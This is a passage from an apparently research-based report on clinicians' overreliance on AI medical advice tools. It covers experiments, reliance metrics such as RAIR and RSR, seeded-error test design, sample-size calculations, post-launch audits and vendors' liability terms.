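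When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The last figure is imprecise because the very experienced group had only five radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cites these results as evidence that reliance on AI can harm performance.

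The ten correct suggestions at the start imitate how trust builds in practice, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment can't show that they caused the later mistakes. Showing that would require a second group whose first ten suggestions included some errors.

### Learning from feedback

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors adjust their trust in AI when they quickly learn how their patients fared. Its two experiments involved 223 physicians recruited online, 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time, and decided whether to give each one a new drug. Each patient had a label, supposedly from an AI system, indicating high or low sensitivity to the drug. The researchers had made up the labels without using a language model, and the labels were wrong because the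 drug had the same effect in both groups.

After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group.

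| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. Their own treatment choices may be part of the reason. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the other 30. At the programmed recovery rates, she would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, so the labels would have looked right because she had treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive. To discover the mistake, she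 had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

In the second experiment, about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group. But the average physician would have seen about 16 in the "highly sensitive" group recover after taking the drug, compared with 8 in the other group. She left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she had little chance to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often.

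Trusting the labels at first was reasonable, since the physicians had no other information about the patients and no reason to think the system was faulty. But 60 rounds of immediate feedback didn't change their minds, which is worrying. In the first experiment, neither their general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they rated this system had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues had previously found the same pattern in members of the public, using a classification not explicitly described as AI-based. People may therefore defer to classifications in general rather than to AI in particular.

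Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was very artificial. A real doctor knows far more about her patients, but she gets much poorer feedback. A patient on the wrong dose may do well anyway, or do badly for some other reason, and the doctor rarely sees what would have happened on the right dose.

### Fluent writing

Clear, confident writing is a fair sign of competence in a human author, because people who don't understand a subject usually struggle to write well about it. But a language model writes just as smoothly when no source supports what it writes. Doctors who judge its answers by how well they read may therefore trust them too much.

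Some doctors recognise this risk in themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, some participants said that fluent, plausible-sounding answers could cause bias. Three described a case in which a language model's output risked strongly influencing them. Most had also seen a model produce false information, contradictions or invented references.

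Experiments on explanations and citations also give some support to the idea that the style of an AI answer can sway doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In the CORA study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice from a language model much less often when it came with a supporting citation. But explanations and citations give doctors reasons to believe an answer, so these findings are only indirect evidence about style.

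NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* uses the phrase "fluency trap" to describe a trial in which physicians trained to use AI did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The comparison group received ChatGPT's advice without the errors, so the trial shows the effect of the errors rather than of the prose. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people in which fluent explanations from language models swayed laypeople, but physicians did not show the same pattern. Physicians did defer more to the AI when they saw its advice before forming their own opinion.

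Sánchez treats the effect of fluent writing on clinicians as untested, which seems right. Researchers could test it directly by giving doctors the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy prose. Overreliance doesn't require fluent writing, though, since the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed suggestions that were little more than a category.

### Questions outside the doctor's specialty

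Doctors working outside their specialty have less knowledge to help them recognize a wrong answer. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray, a short history and advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. All the advice came from human experts and none from a language model, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

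Among the internal medicine and emergency physicians, 41.7% gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, compared with 27.5% of the radiologists. The wrong advice was resisted both times by 17.3% of the internal medicine and emergency physicians and 28.3% of the radiologists. The radiologists were also better at recognizing poor advice. When the advice was wrong, their ratings of its quality fell 2.5 times as far as the other physicians' ratings.

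The stated source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. The radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but they relied on it no less in their diagnoses. A doctor's stated scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that she will catch its mistakes, and a survey of doctors' trust in a tool could give a badly wrong estimate of how much they rely on it.

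Together with Dratsch and colleagues' results by experience level, this is fairly good evidence that people with less expertise follow wrong advice more often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more with wrong AI output. The German trainees made the related point that general practice is exposed because it covers a very broad field and doctors often have no colleague nearby to ask.

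These experiments compared different people, though, not the same doctors working inside and outside their fields. A surgeon who looks up an unfamiliar drug knows she lacks expertise and may take more care than usual. More than a quarter of the radiologists failed both times on a task within their own specialty. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would follow wrong advice, so a hospital can't assume that its experienced staff are safe.

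### Time pressure

When a doctor with a full waiting room stops to check an AI summary, there is less time for other patients. This pressure probably leads doctors to check less, but there is little direct evidence for that here. Gaube and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which physicians rated more time to evaluate and apply guidelines as the most helpful measure for reducing differences in practice between physicians. The survey didn't concern AI, and people may blame a lack of time for habits that have other causes.

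Clinicians can rely too much on AI even without time pressure. The physicians in the X-ray and drug experiments worked online, with no patients waiting, and still followed wrong advice. Some of them probably hurried anyway, since people in online studies often want to finish quickly. If a shortage of time does increase overreliance, these experiments understate how often busy doctors accept errors. Telling hospital staff to check more wouldn't be enough in that case, because they would also need time to do it.

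### Checking only what looks surprising

In May 2026, NBC News published interviews with doctors about OpenEvidence. Most said they opened the sources behind its answers only when they got an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, which quotes NBC's report. But Kassel Galaty, an emergency physician, said she usually clicks through to the cited papers, according to Mint's account of the same interviews.

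The interviews are the main evidence here on whether doctors open a summary's sources, but the doctors weren't a random sample, and people tend to overstate how carefully they work. Records of which links users open would be much better evidence.

Checking surprising answers is a sensible way to save time. Suppose a doctor gets 1,000 answers in her own field, 20 of them wrong, and is surprised by 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. If she checks only the answers that surprise her, she will check 61 and, if her checks are reliable, catch 12 errors. Checking 61 answers at random would catch about one.

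The other eight errors look plausible to her, and she will never check them if she only looks into answers that surprise her. Outside her field, she might be surprised by only 20% of the wrong answers, so 16 of the 20 errors would get past her. These percentages are invented, but surprise is bound to be a less reliable check where a doctor has weaker expectations.

This habit can lead a doctor to check a correct answer but accept a wrong one. In the heart failure example, a doctor who half remembers the usual dose of 49/51 mg would be surprised by the correct answer, 24/26 mg, and open the label. If the tool wrongly gave 49/51 mg, she would have no reason to check because the answer would match her memory. The missing 36-hour warning wouldn't surprise her either, and omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found.

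An answer may also match a doctor's expectation because she included that expectation in her question. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians' input can push a language model toward either accurate or harmful advice. Mint reports that doctors told NBC they use OpenEvidence to double-check diagnoses. A doctor who types in her suspected diagnosis and gets it back may feel she has a second opinion when the model has partly repeated her own.

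The X-ray experiment illustrates how clinicians come to accept plausible errors. Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lung, places where readers are known to miss things. Physicians who didn't look there had no finding of their own to contradict the advice.

Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians received written cases in neurocritical care (intensive care for brain injuries and similar conditions) with AI advice attached. When the advice was designed to favour a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected that someone had manipulated the advice. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Hudes does not specify whether a language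 model produced the advice.

The count of two understates how well the physicians did. A doctor can reject a recommendation as unwise without suspecting tampering, and the physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions. The 49.4% is also probably too high an estimate for ordinary mistakes, because people who write harmful advice on purpose can make it convincing, while some of a tool's accidental errors will be obvious to any doctor.

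### Whether reliance can be rational

If a tool is right more often than a doctor, she will do better on average by accepting its answers than by ignoring them. What looks like overreliance in an experiment may therefore be a sensible policy that fails because of how the researchers designed the experiment. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of a *JAMA* article, raises the possibility that supervision by physicians sometimes makes AI advice less accurate, because physicians can be poor judges of when to trust a model.

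This is a good argument for using accurate tools, but it doesn't excuse errors that a doctor could have caught. Suppose that on 100 questions, a doctor alone would make 25 mistakes and the tool makes 8. In 5 of those 8, the tool's answer conflicts with something in front of her, such as an eGFR she typed in herself. She makes 8 mistakes instead of 25 if she accepts every answer, but only 3 if she catches and corrects those 5.

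But she has to catch them without rejecting too many correct answers. If general suspicion leads her to catch the five but also to replace ten of the 92 correct answers with wrong ones, she ends up with 13 mistakes, more than if she had accepted everything. Missing an error can be reasonable when finding it would take a long search and little depends on the answer. The most important failures are those where a quick look at the available information would have prevented serious harm.

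The experiments only partly separate these cases. The studies by Dratsch and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues, like the 2026 preprint, compared how physicians did with wrong advice and with right advice, so the gaps combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice. Some physicians who failed with wrong advice would have failed without any. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports a cleaner estimate from a randomised study of 457 clinicians, in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. That effect is much smaller than the other gaps suggest, but it shows that the AI advice made clinicians do worse.

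At least some of the errors in these experiments were detectable. More than a quarter of the radiologists in the X-ray study rejected the wrong advice both times. In the drug experiments, the recoveries that contradicted the labels appeared on the screen after every decision.

Evidence from actual patient care is more reassuring, though limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before specialist visits. An analysis of the physicians' notes could not reliably distinguish those written with the chatbot's help from those written without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about overreliance, because accepting one wrong suggestion among many sound ones would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

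Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. The harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes in 67 of those encounters (58%). The reviewers also counted 118 encounters in which an existing risk to the patient was fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the researchers judged related to the tool.

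A tool can therefore leave average outcomes about the same while clinicians enter a substantial share of its harmful recommendations into patients' records. The reviewers worked retrospectively, so they couldn't determine how many of those 67 plans the clinicians would have written without the tool.

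## Measuring overreliance

The preprint *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* cites a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. But if a tool is usually right, average accuracy can rise even when doctors accept nearly all of its wrong answers. To measure overreliance, a hospital has to look separately at what its doctors do when the tool is wrong.

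### What average accuracy hides

The CORA study, described in an August 2026 preprint, is a good worked example because the researchers recorded each physician's answer before and after the AI's advice. CORA is a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system for dermatology. For this study, it searched guidelines and a textbook, and a language model (Llama-4 Scout) used the retrieved passages to choose an answer.

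Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which makes 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone. She then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed her own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Subtracting the published counts from one another gives this breakdown:

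| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 87 correct decisions, or 11.8 percentage points. CORA was wrong in only 17 of the 23 harmful reversals. In the other six, a physician abandoned a right answer that CORA agreed with, perhaps by mistake or after reconsidering. Those six count as harmful reversals, but they can't be cases of following wrong advice.

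There were only 48 cases in which CORA could have misled a physician who was right. Even if the physicians had switched to the wrong answer in all 48, accuracy would still have risen to 78.4%, and reporting only that figure would have made the result look like a success.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that count only the decisions where either the clinician or the AI was right at first, but not both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the AI was right:

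RAIR = (clinician first wrong, AI right, clinician switches to the right answer) / (clinician first wrong, AI right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the clinician was right:

RSR = (clinician first right, AI wrong, clinician keeps the right answer) / (clinician first right, AI wrong)

Ideally, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) would both be 100%. In the CORA study, RAIR was 110/171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31/48, or 64.6%. The physicians therefore gave in to bad advice about as often (35.4%) as they failed to benefit from good advice (35.7%).

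The two measures also explain why average accuracy is so insensitive to overreliance. If *a* is the share of all decisions where only the AI is right at first, and *b* is the share where only the clinician is right, then

change in accuracy = *a* × RAIR − *b* × (1 − RSR)

For CORA, *a* is 23.2% and *b* is 6.5%, so the physicians gained 14.9 points from good advice and lost 2.3 to bad advice, a net gain of 12.6. Six other reversals account for the difference between 12.6 and 11.8. As a tool improves, *b* shrinks, and average accuracy becomes a weaker measure of how doctors handle the tool's errors.

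Both measures require the clinician to give an answer before seeing the tool's output. Without that first answer, nobody can tell whether a doctor who agrees with the tool followed it or would have given the same answer anyway. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* notes that two earlier trials of language models compared physicians' performance with and without a model, but did not show whether physicians would change an initial decision after AI advice.

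Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the clinician and the AI start with the same answer, because reliance can't be observed there. This is reasonable, but it means RSR doesn't capture the real danger that a doctor who types a wrong diagnosis into her question and gets it back may stop looking for other diagnoses.

A study should report RAIR and RSR side by side. A doctor who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and a doctor who never switches has the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR. A combined score can hide such a trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 points, yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than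 without (40.0%).

The overreliance rate also depends on the denominator. CORA's 17 reversals are 35.4% of the decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, 7.8% of the 219 decisions where only one of the two was right, and 2.3% of all decisions. A vendor could truthfully quote the lowest figure as its overreliance rate, so a buyer should ask which denominator the vendor used.

Schemmer and colleagues also set a stricter standard, under which people rely appropriately only if they do better with the AI than they or the AI would do alone. The CORA physicians did not meet it, because they did no better than CORA alone, which was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The preprint nevertheless places them in the "appropriate-reliance quadrant" because both rates were above one half. That label seems too generous for physicians who gave up a right answer in more than a third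 of the cases where CORA contradicted it.

All these measures give every error the same weight. Guo (2024) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance for being binary. A binary count treats a slightly outdated follow-up interval the same as a missed warning about angioedema, so a hospital should count serious errors separately.

### Weight of advice and the acceptance rate for wrong advice

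When the answer is a number, such as a patient's yearly risk of stroke, researchers often use the weight of advice (WOA), which measures how far the clinician moves towards the tool's figure:

WOA = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor puts the risk at 4%, the tool gives 8% and she settles on 6%. Her weight of advice is 2/4, or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. (Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, print this fraction upside down, so anyone who copies the formula from there should invert it.)

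The weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. It also doesn't reflect whether the advice was right. A weight of 1 is the best result when the advised figure is correct and the worst when it is dangerous, so averaging the two kinds of cases would be meaningless.

The acceptance rate for wrong advice is simpler and better suited to AI summaries:

acceptance rate = (wrong-advice cases where the final decision contains the AI's error) / (all wrong-advice cases)

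This method doesn't require clinicians to answer before seeing the summary, so they can use the tool as they normally would. It also works for omissions. If the summary leaves out the required 36-hour gap between enalapril and sacubitril/valsartan, the scorer checks whether the doctor's plan omits it too.

The rate overstates overreliance because it includes clinicians who would have made the same mistake anyway. In the CORA study, CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians' final answer was also wrong in 61 of these, but in 44 of those 61 they had been wrong from the start. Suppose 40% of doctors prescribe 49/51 mg after reading a wrong summary, and 15% of similar doctors choose that dose without the tool. The summary then accounts for 25 of the 40 percentage points.

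Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that most reliance measures assume a single right answer, which the user accepts or rejects. Users of a language model may adopt one sentence of an answer and reject the next. They suggest comparing the user's draft with her final text, for instance by counting the edits. This could show how much a doctor copied, but she might copy twenty sound sentences and delete the one that mattered. For clinical summaries, it's better to decide in advance which details are critical and score each one.

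Questionnaires are a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (*r* = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Researchers have also rarely used these measures with doctors. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews or classifying birds. The formulas apply to medicine too, but typical values from those studies probably don't.

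### Citations and switching in the CORA study

The CORA physicians changed their answers more often when they had judged at least one citation supportive, whether CORA was right or wrong. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they switched in 93 of 121 decisions (76.9%) with a citation they judged supportive and in 17 of 50 (34.0%) without one. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 decisions (34.8%) with such a citation, compared with 23 of 25 (92.0%) without one.

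The study doesn't establish that supportive-looking citations make physicians give up right answers, because the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random. Each physician judged for herself whether the citations supported CORA's answer, after seeing that answer and before settling on her final one. A physician who already doubted herself might read an ambiguous passage generously and then switch, so that her doubt explains both the rating and the switch. Or she might click "Supports" and then feel inconsistent if she rejected the answer. The researchers told physicians to rate the citations independently of whether they thought CORA was right, but nobody can check how well they did this.

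The sample is also small. With 48 decisions among 46 physicians, about one each, the study can't identify which physicians were prone to overreliance. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%, and the interval for the 92.0% starts at 79.2%. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

It was also reasonable to give weight to the citations. In decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right 84% of the time (121 of 144) when the physician judged a citation supportive, and 67% of the time (50 of 75) when the physician did not. Physicians who switched after seeing a supportive citation corrected 93 mistakes and introduced 15 new ones.

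It is unclear how much of this applies to a doctor reading an AI summary. CORA's model selected a listed option and wrote no prose. The right answer was also always on the screen, and the format made omission errors impossible.

The physicians also had to rate every source before they could continue, with the relevant sentences highlighted. Many doctors open sources only when an answer surprises them, so this requirement may have increased checking. In the 25 decisions where physicians saw no support for CORA's wrong answer, they had to read the passages to find that out. Without the rating step, they might have resisted fewer wrong answers than the overall RSR of 64.6% suggests.

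Every physician answered alone first and then with CORA, so some of the changes in their answers may have come from thinking about the question again. The study had no group that reconsidered without help, and none that saw CORA's answers without citations.

### Designing a seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, researchers put mistakes into AI answers about invented patients and count how many clinicians act on them. CORA's mistakes arose naturally, which made them realistic but rare, and the average physician encountered only two. Seeding gives researchers enough errors to count and lets them choose which cases contain them.

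The errors should resemble those the tool actually makes. A hospital can find these by putting some of its own questions to the tool and checking the answers, then reuse the unsupported additions, overstated recommendations and omissions it finds. Errors invented from scratch can easily be too obvious or too persuasive.

For the heart failure case, the team would prepare three versions of one answer. The first gives the right dose, 24/26 mg, and mentions the 36-hour gap. The second gives the wrong dose, 49/51 mg. The third gives the right dose but leaves out the gap. All three should have the same tone, a similar length and working citations, so that the wrong ones don't stand out. Clinicians also need access to the drug label, because the test is only fair if they can find the error.

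Each clinician then sees every case once, in a version that a computer picks at random. The share of wrong answers has to be a compromise. If it were 3%, a clinician would have to read 100 answers to see three errors, but if it were 50%, she would soon distrust them all. One in five is probably workable, though it may still make clinicians more alert than they are in their usual work.

A test of overreliance needs to compare clinicians who get correct AI advice, clinicians who get wrong advice, and clinicians who work without the tool but with their usual references. Without the no-tool group, researchers can't tell how much of the difference in performance between the other groups comes from wrong advice doing harm and how much comes from correct advice helping. The mammogram and X-ray experiments had this problem.

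The CORA counts show how misleading the gap in accuracy can be. Physicians' final answers were right 89.6% of the time when CORA was right and 33.7% when it was wrong, a difference of 55.9 percentage points. But their first answers were already less accurate on the questions CORA got wrong (52.2% right, against 73.4%), presumably because those questions were harder. That initial difference accounts for 21.3 points of the gap. Correct advice then raised accuracy by 16.1 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 18.5. Only the last figure, about a third of the gap, measures harm. Assigning the errors at random removes the difference in difficulty, and comparison with the group without the tool separates the gain from correct advice from the harm from wrong advice.

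*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, which is direct evidence of harm. The article also says that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This figure is more likely an odds ratio, since a tenfold increase in probability would require a baseline of 10% or less.

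A study can get a baseline from the same clinicians, rather than a separate group, by withholding AI advice on some cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each clinician managed four to six written cases, with AI advice for all but one randomly chosen case. Without advice, clinicians chose an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). With cases this hard, about half of the clinicians who fail after wrong advice might have failed anyway.

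The researchers must also decide whether to record each clinician's first answer. This lets them calculate RAIR and RSR, but it makes clinicians think before they see the advice, which is itself a safeguard. A test of ordinary use should skip the first answer and compare acceptance rates with the group that had no tool.

Two specialists should score the final plans without knowing which version of the answer each clinician saw. Someone first removes any mention of the AI tool from the plans, since a phrase such as "per the summary" would reveal the clinician's group. The specialists use criteria the team fixed in advance, such as whether the plan contains the 49/51 mg dose. They should record separately whether the clinician noticed the mistake, because a clinician may avoid a wrong dose out of habit without realising that the summary recommended it.

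Participants shouldn't know which answers are wrong. The invitations to the CORA study didn't disclose that any were. Such concealment calls for an ethics review and a debriefing before the clinicians leave. Each clinician should see every seeded error next to the correct answer and its source. Otherwise, a doctor could learn a wrong dose from the test and later give it to a real patient. The debriefing is also the best time to ask clinicians why they accepted an error. Researchers should also ask them not to discuss the cases with colleagues who haven't taken the test.

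### How many clinicians a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a safeguard reduces the acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 25%. It gives the tool with the safeguard to one randomly chosen group and the tool without it to another. The number of wrong-advice decisions it needs in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

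Here *p*₁ is 0.40 and *p*₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the test's power). The result is 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 decisions per group.

This formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same clinician are not, because a careful doctor tends to be careful every time. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike one clinician's decisions are, with 0 meaning no more alike than decisions by different people and 1 meaning identical. If each clinician makes *m* decisions, the hospital has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With three decisions each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.4, so each group needs 210 decisions from 70 clinicians, or 140 clinicians in all.

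Showing each clinician more errors reduces the number of clinicians needed, but not proportionally. With ten wrong answers each, the multiplier rises to 2.8 and the hospital still needs 42 clinicians per group. The correlation of 0.2 is also an assumption. At 0.4, the three-error test would need 90 clinicians per group, so a small pilot to estimate the correlation would be worthwhile.

If one answer in five is wrong, each clinician has to work through 15 cases to see three errors. At the sepsis experiment's median of 106 seconds per decision, that takes about 27 minutes, which is reasonable to ask. But recruiting 140 clinicians is hard for all but large hospitals, so smaller ones could run a test together.

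The hospital can use the other 12 answers, which are correct, to check whether the safeguard makes clinicians reject good advice. Each group of 70 clinicians would make 840 such decisions. With the same correlation of 0.2, these provide about as much information as 260 independent decisions, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of correct advice from 80% to just under 70%.

Most hospitals can't run a study large enough to detect small effects. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 1,470 independent decisions per group. A study that uses RSR also needs more wrong answers, because RSR includes only clinicians whose initial answer was right. In the CORA study, 48 of 92 were initially right, so a test with similar questions would need nearly twice as many wrong answers.

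The analysis also has to account for decisions being grouped by clinician. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of automation bias in breast imaging, treated its 20 residents as clusters and corrected for their small number. Treating every decision as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were. The cases can cause the same problem, because results from a test with only three different seeded errors may reflect those errors more than the safeguard.

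### Monitoring after launch

Once clinicians use a tool for real patients, nobody can ethically plant errors in its answers, so the hospital has to rely on usage records and audits of a sample of answers. Usage records are easy to collect and cover every user, but they don't show whether an answer was right.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how often users click on sources and ask follow-up questions. They argue that heavy reliance with little verification may be a sign of overreliance even when the usual measures look fine. But a click doesn't show that the doctor read the relevant passage, and a doctor who opens none of the tool's sources may have checked the drug label in another window. Opening few sources can also be sensible, so the click rate is most informative for questions about doses, pregnancy or kidney disease, where a hospital would expect doctors to check. Even for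 these questions, the rate doesn't show whether the summary left out relevant information.

The time a doctor spends on an answer has similar problems as a measure of overreliance. A specialist may need only five seconds to confirm what she already knew, and a long reading time may mean that she was interrupted. Very short times are more useful when the answer is new to the doctor. If she signs a prescription ten seconds after the tool gave her an unfamiliar dose, she almost certainly didn't look it up.

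An override occurs when a doctor does something other than what the tool advised. Many AI evidence tools have no button for accepting or rejecting an answer, so to identify overrides, someone has to compare the answer with the order in the patient's record. Even then, the override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and doctors override 30, a rate of 3%. They may have caught every error, or they may have accepted all 30 errors and rejected 30 sound recommendations.

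Only an audit can distinguish these two cases. Reviewers take a random sample of answers, check each one against the sources and the patient's record, and note what the doctor did. But errors are rare, so the sample may contain too few to measure how often doctors accept them. If 3% of answers are wrong, an audit of 200 answers will find about six errors. If doctors accepted three of the six, the acceptance rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%. Sampling high-risk questions more heavily should find more of the errors that matter, but the hospital would need to correct for this when estimating an overall rate. Reviewers also can't tell what the doctor would have done without the tool, and they may judge her more harshly if they know the patient did badly.

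*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes starting the audit before launch. Clinicians record their own diagnosis and plan, the tool answers the same cases separately, and reviewers sort the cases by who was wrong. This shows whether the tool fails on the same cases as the clinicians, where a second opinion is of little use. The tool shouldn't see the clinician's opinion first. In one trial cited in the paper, a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

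The CORA counts fit this scheme. Physicians' first answers were wrong in 29.2% of decisions and CORA's in 12.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions, but both were wrong in 44, or 1.6 times as many. In a worked example, Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if this ratio is above 1.2. That limit seems impractical, because they calculate that a tool whose errors are independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The proposal is also untested, but the four-way count is still worth making because it shows where doctors could catch the tool's mistakes and where they probably couldn't.

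Amoei and colleagues recommend that after launch, the hospital repeat the count on samples from practice and order a new audit whenever the tool changes materially. A tool may become more accurate on average while its remaining errors become concentrated in cases that doctors also get wrong. Doctors may also check its output less as they get used to it.

All of this requires access to the tool's logs. Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to make log access a condition of purchase, but that doesn't help a hospital whose staff have signed up for a free tool on their own. Such a hospital can still run a seeded-error test, which requires only volunteers and edited copies of the tool's answers.

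## Disclaimers and warnings

A disclaimer is a fixed statement that the output may be wrong or does not replace professional judgment. It can limit a vendor's liability, satisfy a legal rule, or make doctors check answers more carefully, but a disclaimer that does one of these things may not do the others. Vendors' terms of use thoroughly shift responsibility to the doctor, while the main US and EU rules require something other than a disclaimer. The only randomised trial in a clinical setting to test whether disclaimers change behaviour involved medical students. It found no effect, but it could easily have missed a large one.

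### Who is responsible under the vendors' terms

OpenEvidence's *Terms of Use* (2025) make doctors "solely responsible" for evaluating the information and for how they use it in treatment. DynaMed's *Terms of Use* (2025), which cover its AI tool, Dyna AI, have similar terms, as do epocrates' *Terms of Use* (2023), which cover an app that doctors use to look up drugs.

| | Date of terms | What the doctor must do | What the company accepts |
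|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | May 2025 | Evaluate the information and take sole responsibility for using it | Total liability of at most $100 |
| DynaMed | March 2025 | Assess AI output before relying on it, including human review of its accuracy | No liability for damages, including personal injury |
| epocrates | April 2023 | Evaluate and independently verify the information | No liability for damages, including personal injury |

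Suppose the woman in the heart failure example develops angioedema because the tool left out the 36-hour gap, and she sues both her doctor and OpenEvidence. Under the terms, the company would owe the doctor no more than $100 and could ask the doctor to pay its legal costs. The terms also warn that the content does not cover all precautions, warnings and interactions, and the missing 36-hour gap is an omission of that kind. A court might not enforce all of these terms, because the limits apply only as far as the law permits and the patient never agreed to them.

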